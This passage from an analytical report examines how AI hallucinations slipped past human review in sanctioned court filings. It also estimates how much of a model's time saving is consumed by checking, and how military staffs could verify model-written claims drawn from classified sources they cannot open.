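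*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, gives the fullest account of lawyers relying on one another. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, drafted and signed two motions in a prisoner's lawsuit. His supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. Cranford corrected typos but did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, the head of the group, replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes to one of the motions. He had only skimmed the facts and headings because Reeves had already reviewed it.

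The prisoner's lawyers spotted five false citations about a week after the first motion. Reeves had known that firm policy restricted ChatGPT and required full checks, but Butler Snow told the court that the convenience of AI had tempted him. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar authorities.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used AI to write an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers put the material into a ten-page brief. Those lawyers didn't know it came from AI and didn't ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong in some way.

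Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, could not verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. They sent a new version the same day that removed those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner threw out the briefs, refused the client's request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the fake cases had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in one of his own orders.

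In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in *Lnu v. Blanche*, fining the lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practicing before it for six months, Vaquill reports. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors, but the judges wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized in that motion.

### Why signers didn't look

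In the cases where several people handled a draft, each could point to someone else who should have known whether the citations were real. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they worked independently, but they would catch no false citations if each left the citations to the other.

That division of labor had apparently worked before AI. Lunsford said that he and Reeves usually took citations from earlier briefs in similar cases, and that whoever added a citation was responsible for its accuracy. After the scandal, Butler Snow hired another firm, whose 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the group's filings since April 2023 and found no other fabrications. The group had apparently managed with little cross-checking for years because the people adding citations used real ones. The same could happen on a military staff. An executive officer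 who rarely finds a fault in the intelligence officer's paragraphs learns to skim them, and may keep skimming after a model starts to write them.

The reviewers in these cases also responded badly to the first warning. Wilner's email should have prompted the lawyers to check the whole brief, but they removed only the citations he had named. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

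Similar failures occur outside advocacy. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Each later told a senator that someone on his staff had used AI and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Sharp's judgment also describes an expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation whose report for a Minnesota court cited nonexistent academic articles. None of these people was trying to win a case for a client, so an advocate's incentives can't fully explain the failures.

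The court record is seriously biased because judges never hear about fake citations that a colleague catches before filing. The cases therefore show how internal review fails, but not whether it usually does.

### Have sanctions reduced the problem?

Manasco thought the usual penalties were not working. She wrote that there would not be so many cases to cite if fines and public embarrassment deterred lawyers. She may be right, but the number of cases can't prove it.

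Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, 5% contain a fabrication, and courts catch a tenth of those. That produces 50 cases. The next year lawyers file 40,000 such briefs, 2% contain a fabrication, and courts catch a quarter of those. That produces 200 cases, four times as many, even though the share of briefs with a fabrication has fallen by more than half.

Both changes in this example are realistic. Lawyers use AI more than they did in 2023, and opponents and judges now know to look for fake cases. Charlotin has built software that checks references. An ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026) reports that courts have also begun to criticize lawyers who fail to notice fake cases in the other side's filings. In at least two cases, judges denied such lawyers their fees or other relief.

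Growth in the database may also be slowing. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) gave a total of 719 in January, and Charlotin's page showed 1,455 on May 17. That is very roughly five or six new cases a day, compared with five a day from May to October. The steadier pace could mean that lawyers and the public have become more careful, or that Charlotin and his contributors can process only so many decisions. Fabrications may also have become harder to spot, as when a brief misdescribes a real case.

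The individual cases are better evidence about deterrence, and they are discouraging. Schwartz did not believe that ChatGPT could invent a case, so the threat of a fine for citing invented cases would have had little effect on him. Reeves knew the risk and the rules and still did not check. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal, *LeTennier*, with 23 fake citations, many of which the lawyer filed after learning of the problem. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, and the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones.

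Penalties are also uneven. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as leading to a professional sanction. Where an entry gave a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, which may be less than a large firm charges for a day's work. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel only reminded a lawyer to take care, though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Some recent penalties are much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended the case as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer to pay almost $39,000.

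Some courts do seem to be giving lawyers a useful incentive to be candid after an error comes to light. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another 2026 appeal, the judges wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. A headquarters could adopt the same approach. If it punishes officers who admit missing a fabrication as severely as those who conceal it, they will have good reason to stay quiet.

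As with the report on the Chinese ship, we can't calculate a failure rate from caught errors alone, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal to make courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would improve the count of caught cases but would not count the uncaught ones. The audit of Butler Snow's filings came closer to measuring a failure rate, because its reviewers checked every citation in a defined set of documents, including those nobody had questioned. But the lawyers said they had used ChatGPT for citations only in the two known motions, so the clean result is weak evidence of how often lawyers miss a model's errors.

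### From the courtroom to the command post

| | Court filing | Staff document |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a source | Usually minutes, in a legal database | Easy for a line in a higher headquarters' order, hard for a judgment about enemy intent |
| Outside checker | An opponent who gains by finding errors | Usually none |
| Time | Days or weeks in the cases above | Often hours, for all planning |
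| Secrecy | Most cited decisions are public | The reviewer may lack permission to open the source |
| Penalty for the signer | Fine, removal from the case, referral to a regulator | Depends on service rules, and may stay private |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the client, the opponent and the court | Troops and civilians |

Most of these differences make checking harder for a staff than for the lawyers. The lawyers didn't check their sources even though the sources were searchable and, in several cases, they had plenty of time. Lack of time therefore can't be the only reason professionals skip source checks. Giving a staff another hour may not help if everyone assumes that someone else has opened the sources.

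The cases suggest some simple precautions that should also work in a command post. Whoever passes on a draft can say which parts came from a model, which would at least have warned the lawyers at K&L Gates. Each reviewer can record which sources they opened. If one statement turns out to be invented, the staff should check everything else from the same model session, not just delete the line. The newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina mentions a proposal by Shay Elbaum to require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. An analyst could likewise attach the report paragraph that supports each key judgment, where classification allows.

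Spot checks are less reliable for staff work with few errors than for the filings in these cases. Manasco wrote that even a spot check would have exposed the false citations in *Johnson*. In *Lacey*, where about nine of 27 citations were wrong, a reviewer who looked up five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one bad one. In a staff summary with five false statements among 100, the same check would find an error only 23% of the time, so passing it would be weak evidence that the summary was accurate.

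Opposing counsel is the hardest part of the legal system to reproduce in military staff work. In *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *Johnson*, opposing lawyers caught fake citations that the filing side had let through. An enemy commander doesn't read a brigade's intelligence summary and would be unlikely to point out a mistake in it. Even in court this safeguard is imperfect, because opponents miss fakes and may be using the same tools. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI.

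For its most important documents, a headquarters could have an officer from another section try to prove the draft wrong, as an opponent in court would. One detail in Sharp's judgment suggests that a fresh reader can help. In a second lawsuit, Forey had filed papers that cited nonexistent cases, and she could not attend the hearing. The barrister who replaced her came from different chambers, had not helped write the papers, and told the judge that they contained false material.

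## How much of the time saved does checking use up?

People who praise a model's speed usually compare the hours a staff needs to write a document with the minutes the model needs to draft it. But somebody then has to check the draft and repair it. A fairer sum is:

net saving = H − (M + R + pF)

H is the time the task takes by hand, and M is the time it takes to gather the inputs and get a draft from the model. R is the review time, p is the chance that the draft needs repair, and F is how long a repair takes.

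Suppose an analyst needs two hours to write an intelligence summary with 20 factual statements. A model drafts it in 10 minutes, an apparent saving of 110 minutes. A reviewer then spends 10 minutes reading the draft and 15 minutes checking five statements against their sources, at three minutes each. If 30% of drafts need an hour of repair, repairs add 18 minutes on average. The average saving is then 120 − (10 + 25 + 18), or 67 minutes. If the reviewer checks all 20 statements, review time rises from 25 to 70 minutes and the saving falls to 22 minutes.

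Even a saving of 22 minutes may be too high an estimate, because a fuller check finds more to repair. If one statement in 20 is false and the errors are independent, about 64% of these summaries contain at least one false statement. A reviewer who found every error would have to repair all of those summaries, and if each repair took an hour, the saving would be less than two minutes. But many errors take much less than an hour to fix. With 15-minute repairs, the saving would be about 30 minutes.

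The formula counts working time, while a commander mostly cares about elapsed time. If four section chiefs work in parallel and check five statements each, the source checks take 15 minutes instead of an hour, though the staff does at least as much work. The formula also slightly understates the time the model saves, because it treats the analyst's own summary as finished after two hours, when somebody should review that summary too.

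### Errors that get through, and other people's time

The formula does not count everyone's time. If a model's summary is longer than the analyst's would have been, and 30 officers each spend two extra minutes reading it, they lose an hour in total, which nearly cancels out the 67 minutes saved.

An error that gets through can cost far more. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running the older model GPT-4o, to recommend a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players noticed only 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended it because "the machine said it was okay". The mistake nearly cost the team the game, yet a log of planning time alone might well have recorded a saving. (Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.)

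*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) accounts for missed errors without first assuming how long one takes to put right. It divides the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors per task that the tool lets through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, the result is 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if a missed error takes less than ten hours, on average, to put right.

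Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100, so the model was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to undo. The researchers chose the task to expose a weakness and the model is now old, so the size of the loss of accuracy isn't typical. The opposite happened in a trial by Goh and colleagues that Lijo cites, where doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher.

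The same division can help a headquarters decide how much to check. In the example, checking five statements instead of 20 saves 45 minutes of review and leaves 15 statements unchecked. If 5% of those are false, each summary contains an average of 0.75 unchecked errors, so the full check takes an extra 60 minutes per error (45 divided by 0.75). Leaving repair time aside, the full check is worth doing if the average missed error does more harm than losing an hour of staff time. That average is hard to use, however, because most missed errors do almost no harm, a few could kill people, and nobody can sensibly convert deaths into minutes.

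### What the military speed claims measured

The brigade at Fort Polk produced three operations orders in about 23 hours each and issued a complete warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order, according to its planners' account for the Modern War Institute. For one operations order, the plans officer talked for 20 minutes, and the AI tool had a draft ready 30 minutes later.

That talk took place in the twelfth hour of planning. If the order took the usual 23 hours, roughly ten hours passed between the first draft and the finished order. Some of that time went to checking, but the captains don't separate it from revision, briefings and rehearsals, or say how many errors the section chiefs caught. The staff also judged its own work, and no other brigade planned the same missions without AI. The captains may be right that most brigades are slower at the training center, but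 their account can't show how much of the difference came from the tools.

The conditions were also less hurried than in some operations. To plan for 23 hours and still follow the one-third/two-thirds rule, the brigade needed about 69 hours before each mission. If a brigade has only 8 hours to plan, most of the time it saves may have to come from cutting review.

The US Air Force compared people and machines directly in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The task was to develop courses of action, such as options for striking a set of targets with particular aircraft and weapons. After DASH 2, held in August 2025, Major General Robert Claude said the AI had been about 400 times faster than human staff (Breaking Defense, 2025).

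Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 320 seconds per plan against 0.8, which gives the claimed factor of 400. But these times cover only generating the plans, and Claude said that some of the AI's plans would not work and that a person would have to check them. If each check takes five minutes, ten plans need 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write its three. Checking only the three most promising would take 15 minutes.

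Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines created 30 times more options than human-only teams. That ratio doesn't match ten plans against three, so the accounts probably describe different comparisons. The extra options are useful only if someone has time to sort through them. Air University reports that the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance and workload, which might show how long the sorting took.

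DASH 3 provides better evidence because its published results include plan quality. Nellis Air Force Base reports that AI systems took less than a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than people did and that the team saw no hallucinations.

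If those figures are right, the best system planned better and faster than the staff, whose plans needed more checking. Some caution is warranted because the 97% belongs to the best system, and a headquarters with a different one might do worse. The Air Force also evaluated the plans itself, and Colonel John Ohlund, who announced the results, directs the team that led the DASH 2 experiment. The time of under a minute again covers only generating a plan, and someone still has to find the 3% that fail.

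The DASH plans covered fuel, timing, routes and combinations of aircraft. A person or a program can check many of those details against known limits, for example by comparing a route's length with an aircraft's range. The results are therefore weak evidence about checking a written summary of forty reports, which has no such limits to check against.

### What happened when researchers counted the review

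*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, provides an estimate for office work, based on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and government work. Experts estimated that a task took 404 minutes by hand. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its work to the human expert's 39% of the time.

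The researchers assumed that an expert would review every draft and redo the whole task unless the draft was better than the expert's own work. In the formula above, p is then 61% and F equals H. The total is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 saves 44 of the 404 minutes.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speedup, counting only the model's time | Speedup after review and redoing |
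|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of these models, but using it would have cost the experts time. (If experts could keep asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one was good enough, the estimated speedup rose to 1.39.)

Assuming that experts redo every losing draft is pessimistic. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and rated only about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only those, a task would take about 185 minutes and the speedup would be roughly 2.2. In other ways the estimate favors the model, because it assumes that reviewers notice every bad draft and ignores the consequences of the catastrophic ones, which made up about 3% of losing drafts. OpenAI also has an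 interest in good results because it sells the models, although its published figures that account for review are far less favorable than the "100x" in its announcement of the benchmark.

Better models increase the speedup, but review time limits it. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. This measure is more generous than wins alone, so the figure can't be added directly to the table. If experts accepted every win or tie, and drafting and review took as long as before, a task would take about 175 minutes, including 109 minutes of review. Lijo calculates that even if no draft needed repair, the speedup with GPT-5's drafting time could not exceed about 3.6.

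In programming, researchers have measured the time taken instead of estimating it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks, randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025.

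Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and more time writing prompts and waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also had an average of five years' experience on the projects, so they could work quickly by hand. An intelligence officer who has followed the same sector for months may be in a similar position, because a small H leaves less time to save.

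The 19% is uncertain. Lijo reanalyzed the data and got 24% by comparing total hours instead of typical tasks. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. After colleagues reviewed the finished code, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on further fixes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial didn't count the time colleagues spent reviewing.

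The 19% slowdown is too dated to cite as a fact about today's tools. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools and reported in February that ten developers from the original trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while newly recruited developers were 4% faster. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. Current models are newer than the ones used in the repeat experiment.

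The trial's other finding, which may hold for longer, is that developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them slower. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers from early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, though METR warns against taking such answers at face value. Asking officers how much time they save will show a headquarters what they believe, which may be wrong, so it should also time the work.

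There is less evidence about how long people spend repairing AI-made work after its author passes it on. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of AI-assisted programming, reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output.

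This could be the pattern a headquarters should worry about, in which authors save time and reviewers lose it. But the data come from a company with a product to sell and track changes over time without a comparison group, so other changes in how the teams worked may explain part of the growth. The review also says that METR's follow-up left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, which doesn't match METR's own numbers. The review's summary of the Faros data is therefore weak evidence on its own.

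### When checking costs as much as the work

Checking uses up little of the time saved when most of the work is in writing or searching and a reader can test the result quickly. Finding a route that avoids every known minefield may take an hour, but comparing a proposed route with the minefield map takes a few minutes.

Checking takes a lot of time when the work is mostly reading. Suppose the analyst's two-hour summary draws on forty reports that take 100 minutes to read, and writing takes the other 20. The model can save those 20 minutes, but the reviewer still has to read all forty reports to make sure that it left out nothing important. Drafting takes 10 minutes, review 100 and corrections 18, for a total of 128 minutes, eight more than the analyst needed without the model.

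Checking adds no reading time if the officer would have read the source document anyway. A brigade operations officer has to know the division's order whether or not a model has extracted the tasks from it, so checking the list means comparing it with an order the officer has already read. The saving disappears only when the officer was relying on the model to avoid reading the source document.

A better model should need less checking, and Lijo calculates how much less under simple assumptions. Suppose a draft contains at most one error that matters, and a reviewer who looks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it is expected to save more than a minute later. If missing an error loses c minutes and repairing one takes F minutes, checking is worthwhile only when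 the share of faulty drafts, p, is above k/(c − F). The best checking time is then k ln(p(c − F)/k) minutes.

With k at 5 minutes, F at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If 30% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should check each for about 18 minutes. If a better model cuts that share to 3%, about 6 minutes is enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of documents go out with an error. The better model saves the staff time but doesn't make the finished documents more accurate, because the reviewer reduces checking by just enough to cancel the improvement.

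A missed error in an operations order could waste far more than ten hours. If it wastes 100 hours, the threshold drops to about 0.08%. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate was below that, a headquarters would need to check nearly 3,600 drafts of the same kind and find no errors that matter. This simplified calculation ignores false alarms and assumes the reviewer knows how often the model is wrong, but it suggests that a staff that has seen a few dozen clean drafts has little basis for skipping review.

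### Checking only the statements that matter most

A staff without time to check all 20 statements against their sources can start with those where an error would do the most harm. Suppose five statements in the summary, such as a target's location and the positions of friendly troops, account for 80% of the possible harm from errors. Checking them takes 15 minutes. Checking the other 15 would take 45 minutes and address the remaining 20%, so each minute spent on the first five removes twelve times as much risk as a minute spent on the rest.

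A reviewer could rank statements by the chance of an error times the harm it would do, divided by the time the check takes. This is better than ranking by harm alone, since some statements are more likely to be wrong than others and some are quicker to check. Suppose a false troop position would do five times as much harm as a false travel time. If 1% of positions and 10% of travel times are wrong, and a position takes three minutes to check and a travel time takes one, the reviewer should start with the travel times. A staff would have to record its errors for a while to know these percentages, but even rough estimates could be better than guessing.

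Under selective checking, if 5% of statements are false, the 15 unchecked statements include at least one error in about 54% of summaries. Omissions also go unchecked. A false routine line may be repeated in the next day's summary, where it can appear to have a source.

Lijo tested partial checking with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a person. Each faulty brief contained nine financial figures, one of them wrong. When the reviewer checked one figure, it caught 32% of the errors, about twice what a random choice would have caught. This suggests some skill at choosing where to look, but when it checked three figures it caught only 48%, so it still missed about half of the errors. It caught them all when it checked all nine. A person might choose better or worse.

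The importance of a statement also depends on who reads it. A bridge's load limit is a minor detail in a brigade's intelligence summary, but it matters to a tank company that plans to cross the bridge. It would be reasonable for the brigade's reviewer to leave the limit unchecked and for the company commander to assume that somebody had checked it. If the summary marks the limit as unchecked, the commander can ask brigade to verify it, but waiting for the answer uses up some of the company's planning time.

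## How can a claim be checked when the reviewer may not see the source?

Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who isn't allowed to open the source. Under US secrecy rules, documents have a classification level (confidential, secret or top secret), and an officer cleared for secret may not open a top-secret report. Some reports also belong to a compartment, which is open only to people briefed on a particular source or method. Under the need-to-know rule, even someone with the right clearance and briefing may see only what their task requires.

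Under originator control, anyone who has a report needs permission from the agency that issued it before passing it on. An analyst who has read an intercept may therefore not be free to show it to the colleague checking the summary.

### A sentence from a closed intercept

Suppose a division's model can search almost every classified database the division receives. It reads an intercepted call in which an enemy tank battalion commander tells a supply officer to be ready to cross the river by 0300. At 2200 the model drafts a summary for one of the brigades, with the line "The tank battalion will cross at 0300" and a report number. The summary needs approval from the brigade's intelligence officer, a major who has a top-secret clearance but no access to the intercept's compartment.

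The line is plausible, because drones have seen fuel trucks near the bank. When the major enters the report number, nothing comes up, so the major can't see that "be ready to cross" has become "will cross". The drone pictures give some support for a crossing but don't show when it would happen. The battalion may surprise the brigade if the major deletes a true line, and the brigade may move its reserve to the wrong place if the major approves a false one.

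The line could also be a security breach. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also called Directive 505, says that if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output must normally carry the strictest marking of all that data. If this rule applies to the division's model, the major could not normally read any of the model's summaries. Staff may use a different marking where classification guidance supports it, so somebody should have decided that this line was safe to release. If nobody did, the line has leaked part of the intercept, unless the model invented it.

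### Why an invented citation looks like a secret one

The major's search could have failed for any of these reasons:

| Why the source won't open | What the major sees | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The major lacks access | A refusal or no result | Someone in the compartment |
| The report is on another network | No result | Anyone with an account there, perhaps the major at another terminal |
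| The agency withholds the source's identity | A report number and "a source with direct access" | The agency that runs the source |
| The model invented the citation | No result, perhaps with a convincing number and source description | Someone who can search every relevant database |

A search system could help by showing "access denied" for real records, except those whose existence is itself secret. A date and a report number may be enough to show that somebody was listening to a particular headquarters. US policy distinguishes between discovering that a record exists and retrieving it. *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list of published policies, includes a 2009 policy on exempting information from discovery. The correct response to a search for an exempt record is "no result", which is also what the major gets when a record doesn't exist.

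A failed search for a cited source is some evidence that the citation is invented, but the evidence is weaker when the reviewer may open fewer of the real sources. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 citations, two of them invented, and the major may open 90 of the 98 real ones. Ten citations won't open, including the two invented ones, so a citation that won't open has a 20% chance of being invented, compared with 2% for citations in general. If the major may open only 50 of the real ones, the chance falls to 4%.

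### What the sourcing rules require

US rules already require intelligence analysts to cite their sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) calls for a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source, or wherever a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote gives the originator, the date, the classification and an identifier that "enables unambiguous and efficient location and retrieval of the source".

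Analysts may leave out details that are too sensitive for the document, as long as a reader could still find the source "in an appropriately authorized system". When an agency produces a less classified version, the endnote may contain only a single standard identifier. Someone with access can therefore check the claim, but that person may not be the one approving the document.

In a crisis, or in time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, the directive allows an agency to send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days. The major has five hours. The directive may not apply to a brigade's nightly summary at all, because it covers only designated types of product that go to readers outside the agency.

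For a reader who can't open the source, the most useful part of the citation is often the source descriptor, a short note on the source's quality. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) lists points the descriptor can cover, including "source access, validation, motivation, possible bias, or expertise". It also directs analysts to distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgments. In the example, an analyst would separate what the commander said from the conclusion that the battalion will cross.

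A model can make up a source descriptor as easily as a report number. Directive 206 partly guards against this by requiring that the descriptor for an intelligence source come from the source document, and that an analyst who changes it substantially say so and explain why. But only someone who can open the document can tell whether the analyst or the model followed these rules.

Both directives date from January 2015, long before analysts had chatbots. Later amendments to Directive 203 dealt with an ombuds office and annual training. The Federation's list shows no newer version of Directive 206, but one may exist, since the list also omits the amendments to 203. More changes may follow, since the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Intelligence Committee reported in May, has a section on analytic standards.

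McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, argued in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that Directive 203 should be updated because it doesn't address the role of technology in analysis. McMahon wanted AI tools to cite source documents that analysts could open, and to put exact wording in quotation marks. Directive 505, which followed in January 2025, requires agencies to design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206 where relevant, and to keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable".

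Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or the protection of sources and methods prevents it. Because of this exception, the major might not know that a model wrote the line.

ODNI's standard for open-source intelligence, ICS 206-01, is more specific about citing AI. Analysts have to cite an AI tool as a source, with enough detail for a reader to judge its output. According to Pangea Research, ODNI first issued the standard in 2017 and added AI in December 2024.

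Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example descriptor for generative AI, which names the platform and quotes a prompt asking for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader of that descriptor would know how the text was produced, but not whether the cited articles exist.

The standard covers public and commercial information, so it would not apply to a claim that rests only on an intercept. In the report on the Chinese ship, the chatbot had combined open sources with signals intelligence, so somebody would have had to work out which rules applied to which parts.

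An older provision in Directive 206 may help more. It requires agencies to keep a record of any cited source that they don't routinely store, such as a chat transcript, usually for at least a year. If a headquarters saved its model sessions in the same way, along with a log of the records the model retrieved, someone with access could later check whether a citation was invented or referred to a real source that the reviewer wasn't allowed to see.

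### The older problem of human sources

Readers of reports from human sources have long depended on other people's vetting. An officer who reads that an agent saw tanks at a railway station will probably never learn the agent's name. The officer relies on the people who met the agent, on the editors of the report, and on a descriptor that sums up the agent's access and past reliability. The agency can check the agent's earlier reports against later events.

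This arrangement failed badly in the case of "Curveball", an Iraqi defector in Germany who described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. German intelligence questioned him and shared his account with a US defense intelligence service, which distributed almost a hundred reports based on it. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the US service had not tried to check whether he was telling the truth. As in the sanctioned-lawyer cases, people passed on material they assumed someone else had checked.

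The commission described another defector, whom the same service had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. The service did not recall his reports, and analysts used them in that October's national estimate on Iraq's weapons. McMahon traces Directive 203 to the law that Congress passed after that estimate proved wrong.

The line about the river crossing may have had even less vetting than Curveball's claims. German officers had at least met him, but nobody may have read both the intercept and the model's sentence. The major can build something like an agent's track record for the model by counting how often it misstates sources the major can open. That rate is a reasonable first guide to how often the model misstates sources the major can't open, though those may be harder to summarize.

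### Ways to check without opening the source

The directives contain no measurements of how well any of the remedies below work. The times are rough estimates that a headquarters would need to test in an exercise.

One remedy is a model that retrieves only what its user may read. Before the model receives a record, the system compares the record's tags with the user's clearance, compartments and task. *New intelligence sharing strategy shifts from ‘need to share’* (Government Executive, 2008) reports that intelligence officials were already planning to tag data and base access on such attributes. The user should be able to open every real citation, so one that doesn't open is either invented or the result of a technical fault. The major then needs only an ordinary source check, which takes about three minutes. Little restricted information leaks, provided that the tags are right and nobody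 has trained the model on restricted records.

The system has to apply the permissions of both the analyst who requests the summary and the officer who approves it. The major's summary would then leave out the intercept, and the major would not know that anything was missing. Policy also favors wide access in some respects, since Directive 505 applies the principle of "responsibility to provide" to the data that AI systems receive. *Information Sharing*, a chapter of the 2005 commission's report, describes the duty to share as often in tension with the duty to protect sources.

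A second reviewer with access to the compartment can compare the sentence with the intercept. This full source check can catch the change from "be ready to cross" to "will cross". It takes about three minutes if that officer is awake and nearby, but if one such officer serves six brigades, each with ten closed statements, the checks take three hours. The answer reveals little more than that a restricted source supports the sentence. The major has to take the officer's word for it, so the officer should record which report they opened and when.

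Software could do part of this work in seconds. A program with access to the closed database would check whether the cited record exists and contains the passage the model relied on, and would show the major only the result. It would expose an invented report number if it could search every database the model uses. ODNI already has a data specification for source citations, which should make such a program easier to build.

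Confirming that a record exists and contains the cited passage would not show that the passage supports the sentence. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report stating that a suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way on a one-way street. A model might write that the suspect drove "evasively". The check would find the passage, but "evasively" is an interpretation. A reader in a hurry could easily assume that the statement is true because the record was found.

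Even a yes-or-no answer can leak secrets. A six-digit grid reference has a million possible values, but someone who can test it one digit at a time needs no more than 60 guesses. The program should therefore accept only text the model has produced, and security staff should watch for users who keep asking the model for slightly different versions of the same line.

The agency that made the intercept can also write a releasable extract, known as a tearline, which omits whatever would expose the source. It might read, "An enemy tank battalion was preparing to cross the river by 0300." The major could compare the draft with this text and see that "will cross" is too strong. This check takes a few minutes if the agency wrote the extract when it issued the report, but if the major has to request one, it may not arrive before the battalion crosses.

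An extract includes only what the agency was willing to release, and the agency may have cut a detail from the intercept that would make a reader doubt the claim. An extract can also reveal too much. If the enemy captured a document with the exact time of the crossing, they might work out whose call was intercepted.

A reviewer can learn the most by asking the originating agency. Its staff can say whether the cited report exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether they now doubt the source. Comparing a summary with the report alone may not reveal those doubts, and an accurate summary of a fabricator's reports from 2002 would have passed such a check.

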